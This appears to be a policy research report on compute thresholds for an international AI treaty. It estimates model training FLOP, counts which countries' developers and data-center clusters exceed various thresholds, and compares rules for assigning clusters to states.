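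FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words in the training data. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta disclosed 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1-405B, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's paper states the same total, according to *Compute-intensive models*, a table in which Epoch AI explains its estimate for each model.

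Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. Only those parameters go into the formula, so an estimator who uses the advertised total can overestimate training compute severalfold.

The other direct method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, utilization and running time, as in the conversion formula for clusters. For Nemotron-4 340B, Nvidia reported using 6,144 H100s at 41 to 42% of their peak speed, but not how long the run took. The parameter formula gives 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take those chips about 12 weeks at that rate. An inspector who knew the start and end dates could check the run's actual length against that estimate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, lists agreement between the two methods as one way to verify what a developer declares.

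Often a developer discloses too little for either method. Anthropic indicated only that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI inferred between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. xAI said that Grok-2 took more computation than OpenAI's GPT-4, and that Grok-3 took about 15 times as much as Grok-2. From these comparisons and the training time of a cluster of 100,000 H100s, Epoch estimated that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

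The estimate for Grok-3 depends partly on GPT-4's training compute, which Epoch puts between 8.2 × 10^24 and 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP with 90% confidence. Even if GPT-4 used the lowest amount in this range, xAI's comparisons imply that Grok-3 used more than 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so Grok-3 almost certainly passed the American threshold. GPT-4 may or may not have passed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

With no such hints, Epoch works backwards from test scores. For each test, it plots the scores of models with known FLOP and fits a curve. It reads off the FLOP that matches the score of the model in question, then takes the median across tests. When Epoch tried this on models with known FLOP, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate from its test scores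 was 1.5 × 10^25. Epoch doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which do extra computation while answering and so score higher than they would from training alone.

Epoch AI labels an estimate "Confident" if it expects the true figure to be within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" if within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" if within a factor of 30. Its estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra is speculative, so the true figure could be from about 1.7 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

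Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models.

### Developer countries at each threshold

The counts below come from different dates and count Hong Kong as part of China.

| Training run above | Models | Countries of their developers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | At least 324 (May 2025) | 19 (August 2026): Australia, Bulgaria, Canada, China, Finland, France, Germany, Israel, Japan, Poland, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States |
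| 10^24 FLOP | 50 to 100 (mid-2025) | At least 6: the five below and the United Arab Emirates |
| 10^25 FLOP | 33, and possibly up to 22 more (mid-2025) | 5: China, France, Saudi Arabia, United Kingdom, United States |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 or 3 (2025) | 1: United States |

The 324 models come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), and the 19 countries come from Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025). Our World in Data updated its copy of Epoch's data on 19 August 2026. It counts a model for every country where any of its authors' institutions is based, so a single co-author can put a country on the list.

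Counting lines in the downloaded data can overstate the number of models. DataHub, which hosts a copy from March 2026, lists about 3,600 rows for models above 10^23 FLOP and 21,600 for models of every size, but Epoch says its entire database has just over 3,700 models. Line breaks inside the text fields probably explain the difference.

The number of models at 10^24 FLOP is Scher and colleagues' estimate, and the countries are harder to establish. The list of countries must include the five at 10^25 and also the United Arab Emirates, because the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi reported 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens for Falcon-180B (2023), which works out at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. South Korea probably belongs there too, since it produced five of the notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, more than any country except the United States and China. The list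 can't be longer than the 19 countries at 10^23 unless Epoch has missed a developer.

Of the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, 20 came from American companies, six from Google DeepMind, four from China, two from France and one from Saudi Arabia. Epoch assigns Google DeepMind's Gemini models to both the United States and the United Kingdom, and without them the United Kingdom would drop off the list. Epoch puts Saudi Arabia's one model, Aramco's Metabrain, at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If that estimate is more than 10% too high, Saudi Arabia would drop off too. France's two models are both from Mistral, and Epoch guessed at their compute from indirect evidence. Only the United States and China have enough models above 10^25 FLOP that no single correction would remove them from the list.

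This list is about a year and a half old, and developers have trained many models since. Stanford HAI's data, from February 2026, suggest that these models have added few countries to it. Developers in the United States released 50 notable models in 2025, compared with 30 in China, five in South Korea, and one each in Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. That would make South Korea and Canada the most likely additions at 10^25, though Stanford's chart covers only selected places. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up the estimated FLOP of notable models by country, with data to August 2026, and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of the total.

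At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the well-supported cases are Grok-3 and its successor, Grok 4. Epoch AI calls Grok 4 the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch estimates 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but the low end of its range, 5 × 10^25, is below the threshold. All three models come from American companies, so removing Claude Opus 4 would not change the list of states.

### Making a run, hosting it and being able to

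The table lists developers' home states. An inspector may instead need a list of the states where the runs physically took place, or of the states with enough chips to carry one out.

Sometimes all three agree, as with Grok-3, which an American company trained on American soil, in a country that obviously had the chips. The first two may differ for Mistral Large 2. Its developer is French, but Mistral has not disclosed where it trained the model, and Epoch's estimate relies partly on a guess about which cluster the company used. If Mistral rented chips abroad, a French company carried out the run but another state hosted it. Epoch's data have a field for the training data center, separate from the developer's country, but an estimator can use it only for models whose developers have left some evidence of the location.

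A country can have enough chips for a large training run without appearing in a count of past runs. Armenia has 6,144 Nvidia B200s, equivalent to about 14,000 H100s, which could complete 10^26 FLOP in about 12 weeks under the assumptions used earlier for clusters. Yet it is not even among the 19 countries counted at the 10^23 threshold. Spain, Sweden and Taiwan are also missing from that list, though they have research clusters of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents. Bulgaria and Ukraine are on the list, but that doesn't prove they have large clusters, since their researchers could have rented chips abroad or worked with foreign partners.

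A treaty would apply to future runs, so none of these lists exactly matches the states that would be inspected. The list of developers shows who has had the money and motive to train at a given scale, and the list of chip holders shows who could start. The list of past hosts would be the most useful for planning inspections, because inspectors have to go to the chips, but it has the least public evidence behind it.

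### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Estimates of training compute for American models had a wide margin of error and were also biased. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote on 4 December that public estimates had typically been too high, and that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026).

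Vladimir Nesov, who publishes such estimates, gave an example the next day in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). He had estimated that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit precision, but now thinks that several of the models used less than 10^26. By his revised figure, the first estimate was at least three times too high for those models and wrongly put them above the American threshold. Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, doesn't explain the gap, because backslashN reports that Anthropic's totals include it.

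The disclosure covers most of the year's models but not all, and Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Other developers may also still be using well over 10^26. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes that the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their figures, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

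Even so, this is a problem for an inspection trigger at 10^26. If one had been in force in 2026, Anthropic could have released most of its models, including some of the best in the world, without an inspection. The United States would probably still have crossed the threshold because of other companies or Anthropic's largest models, but the runs with the strongest evidence of exceeding it date from 2025. No other country has a known run of that size.

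The list could even become empty. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks that a developer might stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it doesn't limit the speed of its own research. A company that wanted to avoid inspectors would then have a good reason to stop at 9 × 10^25. In May 2025, Epoch projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. Anthropic's disclosure makes the low end look more likely, at least for its own share of the total. But an empty list is only a risk, since companies may also use their growing stocks of chips for bigger runs. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large model, due to start training in January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

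Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for laws on large developers, and McCandlish accepts that this may affect Anthropic more than most. Used as an inspection trigger, that threshold would cover about five developer countries instead of one. Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 FLOP would cover any model trained with at least a fiftieth of 10^26 FLOP.

But a low limit on training runs works only if inspectors can find the chips. BackslashN worries about proposals that would let developers publish better training methods on the assumption that inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If leading models need less computation than previously thought, smaller unmonitored clusters are more dangerous. Nesov replies that the danger depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need, which isn't clear from the disclosure. Anthropic's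 strongest models may be the ones that used more than 10^26 operations.

### What counts toward the total

A model's total also depends on which stages of development the rule includes. Suppose a developer builds a model in four stages:

| Computation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on a large body of text | 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Adjusting the model during reinforcement learning | 1 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 |
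| Generating the attempts that reinforcement learning scores | 2.5 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^25 |
| Using another model to write training data | 1 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 |

These figures are invented, but they show that the same model can be 40% below a threshold of 10^26 or 5% above it.

A rule that left out reinforcement learning would miss some of the most capable models. 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's charts that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 was better than both at predicting text but scored 137. Epoch puts GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25. If o3's pre-training was similar in size to GPT-4o's, a limit of 5 × 10^25 on pre-training would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3. Kaplan warns that developers could also escape such a limit by moving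 ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage.

Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters, then allowing specific exclusions under clear criteria. Pre-training and the parameter updates made during reinforcement learning plainly count. The attempts that the model generates for scoring during reinforcement learning are a less clear case, because generating them is the same kind of computation as answering a customer, but the updates would be impossible without them. A drafter should mention these attempts explicitly in the text.

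Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, raises the same problem across borders. A distilled model might take 10^24 FLOP to train when the stronger model took 10^26. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the smaller developer's state would cross it if the rule adds the two together, but would fall short by a factor of 100 if the rule counts only that developer's own computation. Epoch records the computation used for distillation separately, so an estimator can try both rules for any model with a published figure.

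Fine-tuning could lengthen the list most of all. Epoch doesn't count fine-tuned versions as new models, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which was built from V3, appear as one. California's rule adds later fine-tuning to the computation used in the original training. If a treaty did the same with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it could reach almost any country. Llama 3.1-405B is free to download and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a university that added 10^22 FLOP, about a week's work for 16 H100s, would produce a model above the threshold. Scher and colleagues' separate limit on post-training avoids this because it counts only the new computation.

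## How many states cross each threshold: a worked estimate

A state crosses a possession threshold for single clusters if its largest cluster exceeds it, so an estimator needs to know only the size of that cluster.

Most of these sizes come from Epoch AI's table of clusters. The ranking below uses each country's largest existing cluster that Epoch considered likely or confirmed, as of the table's last update on 6 September 2025. It leaves out entries that Epoch does not treat as a single cluster, counts Hong Kong as part of China, and stops at about 250 H100-equivalents.

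| Country | Largest existing cluster | H100-equivalents | Epoch's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Colossus, Memphis | 200,000 | Likely |
| Germany | JUPITER, Jülich | 23,500 | Confirmed |
| Norway | NexGen Cloud, Hønefoss | 16,400 | Likely |
| China | Anonymised | 12,600 to 15,000 | Likely |
| Switzerland | Alps, Lugano | 10,800 | Confirmed |
| Finland | Nebius, Mäntsälä | 8,000 | Likely |
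| Saudi Arabia | Aramco, Dammam | 7,500 | Likely |
| Japan | ABCI 3.0, Kashiwa | 6,100 | Confirmed |
| United Kingdom | Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,400 | Confirmed |
| Spain | MareNostrum 5, Barcelona | 4,500 | Confirmed |
| Italy | Leonardo, Bologna | 4,400 | Confirmed |
| France | Sesterce, Paris | 4,100 | Likely |
| India | Yotta, Navi Mumbai | 4,100 | Confirmed |
| Sweden | Unnamed | 4,000 | Likely |
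| Israel | Israel-1 | 2,050 | Likely |
| Canada | Unnamed, Quebec | 2,000 | Likely |
| Denmark | Gefion | 1,500 | Confirmed |
| United Arab Emirates | Core42 | 1,300 | Confirmed |
| Singapore | Sustainable Metal Cloud | 1,020 | Confirmed |
| Taiwan | Ubilink, New Taipei | 1,020 | Confirmed |
| Thailand | GreenNode, Bangkok | 1,020 | Confirmed |
| South Korea | NHN Cloud, Gwangju | 1,000 | Confirmed |
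| Brazil | Pégaso, Rio de Janeiro | 640 | Confirmed |
| Russia | Chervonenkis, Sasovo | 500 | Confirmed |
| Poland | Helios, Kraków | 460 | Confirmed |
| Australia | Virga, Canberra area | 450 | Confirmed |
| Netherlands | Snellius, Amsterdam | 440 | Confirmed |

One country has a cluster of at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, five have one of at least 10,000, 22 have one of at least 1,000, and 27 have one of at least 100. If the treaty's threshold were "more than 1,000" instead of "at least 1,000", South Korea would drop out, leaving 21 countries.

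### How solid the entries are

Nine of the 27 entries are only "likely". Counting only confirmed clusters changes the totals to 1, 3, 18 and 26. Norway drops out because Epoch has not confirmed any of its larger clusters. China drops below 10,000, and Canada, Saudi Arabia and Sweden drop below 1,000. The Swedish and Canadian entries come from private correspondence about chips for rent, which outsiders can't check.

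The size of China's cluster has to be inferred, because Epoch rounds Chinese figures to one significant figure. The entry lists 10,000 H100-equivalents and a peak speed of 3 × 10^19 operations a second. Before rounding, the speed must have been at least 2.5 × 10^19, equivalent to about 12,600 H100s at their 8-bit speed. The unrounded H100 count must also be below 15,000, or it would have rounded to 20,000. So the cluster is above a threshold of 10,000 if it exists as described.

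Epoch also lists a confirmed Chinese system of about 30,000 H100-equivalents, but marks it as more than one cluster. Under Scher and colleagues' definition, chips at separate sites count as one cluster if a fast enough link connects them or they work on the same job. China's largest cluster could therefore be twice as big under the treaty as in the table.

Saudi Arabia's largest entry is 19,725 chips from the American company Groq, which Epoch describes as designed only for running models. Drafters who wanted to cover only training hardware might exclude them. Saudi Arabia would still be above 1,000 chips, because the State of AI Report's index includes the 2,800-chip Shaheen III research cluster, which Epoch's table still listed as planned.

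The ranking uses 1,500 H100-equivalents for Denmark, although Epoch's table gives 3,000. Denmark's Gefion cluster has 1,528 H100s, which can't equal 3,000 H100-equivalents at the speed Epoch uses for other H100 clusters. The larger figure probably comes from an advertised speed that assumes the chips can skip zeros in a calculation.

Some clusters can't be matched to a host state. Sesterce, a French cloud company, planned a cluster of 8,192 H100s for Spain and then moved it to "the Nordics". If the cluster is in Sweden or Denmark, it is the largest in that country and would put the country above a threshold of 5,000. An estimator can't assign it to either country, though it must be in one of the Nordic states.

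The largest known cluster is publicly owned in nine of the 27 countries: Australia, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Yet private companies own about 80% of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 40% in 2019, according to Epoch AI. Some of these nine countries therefore probably have unannounced private clusters that are larger than their public ones.

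### Bringing the list up to December 2026

The counts need updating because companies have opened many clusters since September 2025. Other sources add four states. Armenia has 6,144 B200s, equivalent to about 14,000 H100s. Iceland and Portugal each have thousands of GB300s, equivalent to at least about 5,000 H100s. Malaysia has a site with 473 megawatts of IT power, and AI chips drawing 10 megawatts, about 2% of that, would exceed 10,000 H100-equivalents.

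At the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, cloud regions add five states. Ireland had A100s for hire in the 2023 census, and Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa and Turkey had V100s. The evidence for these five is weaker, because an online menu doesn't show whether a region has enough of these older chips to pass the threshold. Argentina, Chile and Peru also had V100s in 2023 but were missing from the later list, so the minimum excludes them.

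The table gives the resulting minimum and a rough upper estimate.

| Threshold (H100-equivalents) | Epoch's table, September 2025 | Minimum, December 2026 | Upper estimate | States that this step adds to the minimum | Evidence that decides the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 6 | United States | Epoch's clusters |
| 10,000 | 5 | 7 | 20 | Armenia, China, Germany, Malaysia, Norway, Switzerland | Epoch's clusters and data centers; State of AI index for Armenia |
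| 1,000 | 22 | 26 | 40 | Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Iceland, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Portugal, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, Thailand, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom | Epoch's clusters; State of AI index for Iceland and Portugal |
| 100 | 27 | 31 | 80 | Australia, Brazil, Netherlands, Poland, Russia | Epoch's clusters, mostly public ones |
| 16 | 27 | 36 | 125 | Indonesia, Ireland, Mexico, South Africa, Turkey | 2023 cloud census |

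The minimum count is conservative for the United Arab Emirates, which it includes only at the 1,000 threshold. In October 2026 a company was installing 35,000 GB300s in Abu Dhabi, and 4,000 of them would exceed 10,000 H100-equivalents. Under a possession trigger those chips count on delivery, so the Emirates is very probably the eighth state above 10,000.

The upper estimate for 10,000 relies on plans. Plans are poor evidence of what exists, but they help to set a ceiling. Epoch AI's table has clusters due by the end of 2026 that would put eight more states above this threshold:

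| Country | Planned cluster | H100-equivalents | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Stargate UAE, first phase | 250,000 | 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Nscale, Loughton | 110,000 | Late 2026 |
| France | Sesterce, Valence | 100,000 | 2026 |
| Finland | Nebius, Mäntsälä expansion | 60,000 | Late 2025 |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain, first phase | 45,000 | 2026 |
| Taiwan | Foxconn | 25,000 | 2026 |
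| India | Yotta, Navi Mumbai expansion | 16,000 | 2025 |
| Italy | iGenius Colosseum | 15,000 | 2025 |

If all of these opened on time, the list would grow from seven states to 15. Iceland and Portugal would join if each has at least 4,000 GB300s. Japan would join if the 5,080 chips that Datasection was installing there are each equivalent to two H100s. These three would bring the total to 18, and the upper estimate of 20 allows for two more states with unlisted private sites.

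At a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the upper estimate consists of the United States, the three states with the largest plans in the table (the Emirates, the United Kingdom and France), China and Malaysia. Huawei's site at Horinger, in China, may have about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Malaysia's large site could hold several times as many if it were full of AI chips, but some of it may still be empty.

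The upper estimate for the 1,000 threshold starts from the minimum of 26 states. It adds the five states with known clusters of 440 to 640, the five whose compute is known only from cloud regions, and Vietnam, where the technology company FPT planned a cluster of about 3,000 H100s. The total is 37, rounded up to 40 to allow for states whose compute isn't publicly known.

Below 1,000, there is much less evidence. The upper estimate doubles from 20 states at 10,000 to 40 at 1,000, and assuming that it doubles again gives 80 at 100. The ceiling at 16 comes from the survey that found built or planned data centers, supercomputers or government clouds in 123 countries outside the United States. A country with none of those probably has no AI cluster, although a university server room could contain one. The earlier guess of a hundred states at 16 falls between the minimum and this ceiling.

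### How sensitive the count is to the threshold

Lowering the threshold from 10,000 to 1,000 adds more states than any other step. To compare steps of different sizes, an estimator can calculate the elasticity of the count:

elasticity = ln(N2/N1) ÷ ln(T1/T2)

The rate at which the number of states rises as the threshold falls is ln(N2/N1) ÷ ln(T1/T2), where N1 is the number of states above the higher threshold, T1, and N2 is the number above the lower threshold, T2. The minimum counts are 7 states at 10,000 and 26 at 1,000, so the rate is ln(26/7) ÷ ln(10,000/1,000) = 1.31 ÷ 2.30 = 0.57. At that rate, cutting the threshold by 10% increases the number of states by about 6%.

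| Change in threshold | States added to the minimum | Elasticity, minimum counts | Elasticity, upper estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 10,000 | 6 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 to 1,000 | 19 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 to 100 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 100 to 16 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

The sudden fall to 0.08 is mostly an artefact of the data. Epoch's table generally excludes recent clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents, so it shows almost nothing about which states have only small ones. Cutting the threshold from 1,000 to 16 would very probably bring in well over ten more states. The increase is only ten using the minimum counts and 85 using the upper estimates, but the upper estimates rest on an assumption about doubling, so they can't settle the true number.

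The elasticity is also unreliable at the top, because it starts from a single state. Confirming one more cluster of 100,000 outside the United States would reduce the minimum elasticity from 0.85 to 0.54.

Drafters are more likely to argue over a factor of two than a factor of ten, so the next table shows how halving or doubling each threshold would change the minimum list.

| Threshold | States that join if it is halved | States that leave if it is doubled |
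|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | The Emirates once its new chips arrive; possibly China and Malaysia | None |
| 10,000 | Finland, Japan, Saudi Arabia, United Kingdom; probably Iceland, Portugal and the Emirates | Armenia, Norway, Switzerland |
| 1,000 | Brazil, Russia | Denmark, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan, Thailand; also the Emirates until its new chips arrive |
| 100 | None documented | None documented |
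| 16 | Any state with a single server of eight H100s | Possibly the five known only from cloud regions |

A threshold of 10,000 is therefore awkward. Seven states are above it, and a factor of two in either direction could change the status of ten. Switzerland's Alps is 8% above 10,000, so a small change in the agreed table of chip speeds could take Switzerland off the list. Several states are similarly close to 1,000. Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand each have 1,024 H100s in their largest entries, which is 128 servers of eight, a common order size. A treaty that set the limit at 1,025 would leave out Singapore and Thailand, but not Taiwan, which has since gained a research cluster of 1,760 H200s.

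### Why a few sites hold most of the computing power

Cluster sizes roughly follow a power law, also called a Pareto distribution. There are many small clusters and a few enormous ones, and the number falls by about the same factor each time the size goes up tenfold. The formula is:

N(above x) = N0 × (x/x0)^−a

N0 is the number of clusters above a reference size x0, and the exponent a sets how quickly the number of clusters above size x falls as x rises. On logarithmic scales, the relationship is a straight line with a slope of −a. The exponent is also the elasticity, which under a power law is the same at every threshold.

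Excluding duplicates, replaced phases and scattered sites, Epoch AI's table contains three existing clusters of at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, 21 of at least 10,000, and about 120 of at least 1,000. The elasticity is 0.85 between the two highest thresholds and 0.76 between the two lowest, so an exponent of 0.8 fits reasonably well. Given 21 clusters above 10,000, the formula predicts 3.3 above 100,000 and 133 above 1,000.

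An exponent below 1 means that the largest clusters hold most of the computing power. If sizes range from m to M, the share of computing power in clusters above a threshold T is:

share = (M^(1−a) − T^(1−a)) ÷ (M^(1−a) − m^(1−a))

If the smallest cluster has 1,000 H100-equivalents, the largest has 200,000 and the exponent is 0.8, the formula predicts that clusters above 10,000 hold 69% of the total. In Epoch's table they hold 74%, or about 820,000 of 1.11 million. The formula is less accurate for clusters above 100,000, predicting 20% where the table shows 36%, because only three clusters are that large, too few to follow a smooth curve.

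Inspectors could therefore have covered about three quarters of the computing power in the table by visiting 21 sites. Sixteen of those sites were in the United States, two in China, and one each in Germany, Norway and Switzerland. To cover the remaining quarter, inspectors would also have had to visit the hundred or so clusters between 1,000 and 10,000, nearly six times as many sites in total.

Extending the curve down to a threshold of 16 gives about 3,600 clusters. Inspectors would have 27 times as many sites to monitor as with a threshold of 1,000, but only about 30% more computing power. These estimates include only clusters as visible as the ones Epoch found. The world has many more, since the table covered only 10 to 20% of global capacity.

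The states that a low threshold adds have very little computing power. The largest clusters in Australia, Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland and Russia total about 2,500 H100-equivalents, just over 1% of Colossus at its 2025 size. This is a good reason to start with clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, as Scher and colleagues' schedule does.

Small clusters still matter to them, because their draft bans training runs that 100 H100s could finish in four months. They also argue that an agreement limited to the United States and China would only delay dangerous AI until the next closest country caught up, probably in a couple of years. If they are right, a threshold of 100,000 would fail even though it would cover a large share of the world's chips. It could still be enough for a treaty that aimed only to slow the largest projects.

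A power law works less well for states than for clusters. In Epoch's 2025 figures, the number of states rises from five at a threshold of 10,000 to 22 at 1,000, an elasticity of 0.64. Between those points the formula fits quite well, predicting about eight states at 5,000 and 14 at 2,000, compared with nine and 16 in the ranking. But it gives 97 states at 100 and 315 at 16, and the United Nations has only 193 members. As the threshold falls, more and more of the newly included clusters are in states already on the list, so the curve for states has to flatten.

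### Counting a state's total instead

The table compares the largest-cluster rule with one based on national totals, using the September 2025 data.

| Threshold | States by largest cluster | States by total | States that only the total adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 2 | China |
| 10,000 | 5 | 8 | Finland, France, Japan |
| 1,000 | 22 | 24 | Poland, Russia |
| 100 | 27 | At least 27 | None documented |

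Japan's largest cluster has only 6,100 H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI lists eight others, including two that SoftBank runs with about 2,000 each. All nine together have about 17,000. France reaches about 13,000 with six clusters. Russia passes 1,000 only because the technology company Yandex has three clusters of 340 to 500 each, and Poland does so only because three research centers have 300 to 460 each.

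France also shows that the definition of a cluster can matter as much as the counting rule. Two of its six clusters are in Paris, belong to Sesterce and have 4,096 chips each. If they are in the same building, a treaty that defines a cluster as all the chips in one place would count them as one cluster of 8,192 chips. France would then cross the 5,000 threshold, which neither cluster crosses alone.

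Every cluster missing from the table makes a state's total too low, whereas missing a small cluster rarely changes the size of its largest. If the table covered 20% of each country's chips, the true totals would be five times as high, and 18 states would exceed 10,000 instead of eight. The ten additional states would be Canada, India, Israel, Italy, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Thailand and the United Kingdom. The real number is probably between eight and 18, because much of the missing capacity belongs to American companies in the United States. Totals can be scaled up in this way, but the sizes of single clusters cannot, since five missing clusters of 2,000 do not make one of 10,000.

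### South Korea at each step

South Korea is a good test, because the threshold and the counting rule both affect whether inspectors would go there.

It would not cross a threshold of 100,000. Investors have proposed a 3-gigawatt campus in the southwest, which Epoch very roughly estimates could hold 5 million H100-equivalents in 2028, but that is only a plan.

South Korea would not cross a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents per cluster, though a single purchase could change this. The government plans a national supercomputer with 8,800 chips in 2026, but the type of chip was uncertain when Epoch recorded the plan. If the chips are H100s, South Korea would stay below the threshold, but 8,800 B200s would be equivalent to about 20,000 H100s, twice the limit. If the rule used national totals instead, South Korea might already cross. Epoch's table lists about 3,300 H100-equivalents in the country,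 spread over six clusters, and multiplying by five to account for missing clusters gives about 16,000.

At a threshold of "at least 1,000" chips, whether South Korea counts depends on one server. A newspaper reported that NHN Cloud's data center in Gwangju had "some 1,000" H100s. With 125 servers of eight H100s each, the data center would have exactly 1,000 and meet the threshold, but with 124 it would have 992 and South Korea would not count. Using national totals would avoid this problem, since South Korea's 3,300 is well above 1,000.

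South Korea certainly crosses the thresholds of 100 and 16 H100 equivalents. Even without the Gwangju site, the internet company Naver has a cluster equivalent to about 700 H100s, and several other clusters in the country exceed 300.

### Beside the training-run count

South Korean developers have trained at least one model above 10^23 FLOP and probably one above 10^24, but none is known above 10^25. The Gwangju cluster could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in about 117 days under the usual assumptions (8-bit numbers at half the peak speed), so South Korea would cross that threshold if states were counted by their chips rather than by their known models.

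The same is true of many other states. The table matches each possession threshold with the run that a cluster of that size could finish in about 117 days.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Run it could finish | States with such a cluster, minimum | States whose developers have made such a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10^27 FLOP | 1 | None known |
| 10,000 | 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10^25 FLOP | 26 | 5 |
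| 100 | 10^24 FLOP | 31 | At least 6 |
| 16 | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 36 | Up to 19 |

The figure of 19 is for runs above 10^23 FLOP, a threshold slightly below the size of the run in that row. The counts also have different dates, and the count of developers above 10^25 FLOP is from mid-2025, but a few extra countries would not eliminate a difference of 21.

Many more states have the chips than have trained a large model. Of the 26 states with a cluster of at least 1,000 H100-equivalents, 12 have no developer known to have done a training run of even 10^23 FLOP. These 12 include Armenia, Malaysia and Norway, all above 10,000 H100-equivalents. Their chips may serve foreign customers or run finished models, but a possession trigger would still bring inspectors to these states.

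Of the 19 countries whose developers have passed 10^23 FLOP, all but Bulgaria and Ukraine are among the 36 states with a cluster above 16.

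## Deciding which state answers for a cluster

The possession counts so far assign chips to the state where they are located. That choice matters for a company like Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud provider with data centers in Malaysia. If a Chinese developer rents a cluster there, Malaysia, Singapore and China are all connected to it. A treaty has to specify which state lets the inspectors in, which produces the records, and which goes on the list.

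### Territory, owner and user

A territorial rule makes the host state answer for the cluster. The host controls the border, the power supply and the police, so nobody can inspect the building without its consent. It also sees servers arrive at customs, but it may not know what a foreign tenant is computing.

An owner rule gives the duty to the home state of the company that owns the chips. That government can fine the company or order it to hand over records even when the chips are abroad, and a cloud company's records show who rented its chips, how many and for how long. The rule needs to define "owner", though, because one firm may own the chips while another runs the data center, and either may be a subsidiary of a parent in another country.

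A user rule assigns a cluster to the developer's home state. This suits a training-run trigger, because the developer knows which model it is training and on what data, and an inspector needs that information. The rule works badly for a trigger based on possession. If nine customers each rented a ninth of Megaspeed's 86,000 chips, none of them would have 10,000, and the whole stock would escape a 10,000-chip threshold.

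All three rules have a basis in international law, as Richardson and colleagues explain in their study of data centers outside the United States. The territorial principle lets a state regulate conduct on its soil or with substantial effects there. The nationality principle lets it regulate its own citizens and companies abroad, including both owners and users. Several governments can therefore have a valid claim to regulate the same data center, but whether any of them can see the data or stop a computation depends on its own enforcement power, the company's cooperation and its agreements with other states.

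### What each rule does to the list

Hawkins and colleagues distinguish three levels of "compute sovereignty": how much AI computing power a country has on its territory, where the providers come from, and where the chip vendors come from. Of the 132 cloud regions with AI chips in their census, American providers ran 87, Chinese providers 39 and European providers six, according to The Decoder.

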